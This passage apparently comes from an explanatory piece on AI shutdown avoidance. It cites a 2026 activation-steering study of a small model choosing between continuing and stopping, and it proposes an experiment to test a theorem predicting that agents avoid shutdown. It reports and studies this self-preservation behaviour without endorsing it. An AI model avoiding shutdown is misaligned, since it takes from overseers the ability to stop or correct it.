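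*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies similar caution to a test in which a small model chooses between continuing and stopping. The paper counts a choice to continue as shutdown avoidance, but not as evidence of a motive to survive.

A direct test of the theorem would need many separately trained agents that understood shutdown but whose training had not taught them how to value it. Experimenters would give them no task that shutdown could interrupt and would vary n, the number of new states the agents could keep returning to. If fewer than n in every n + 1 agents avoided shutdown, allowing for chance and ties, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would be false. Tests so far have varied the instructions, the stakes and the AI's name, but not n.
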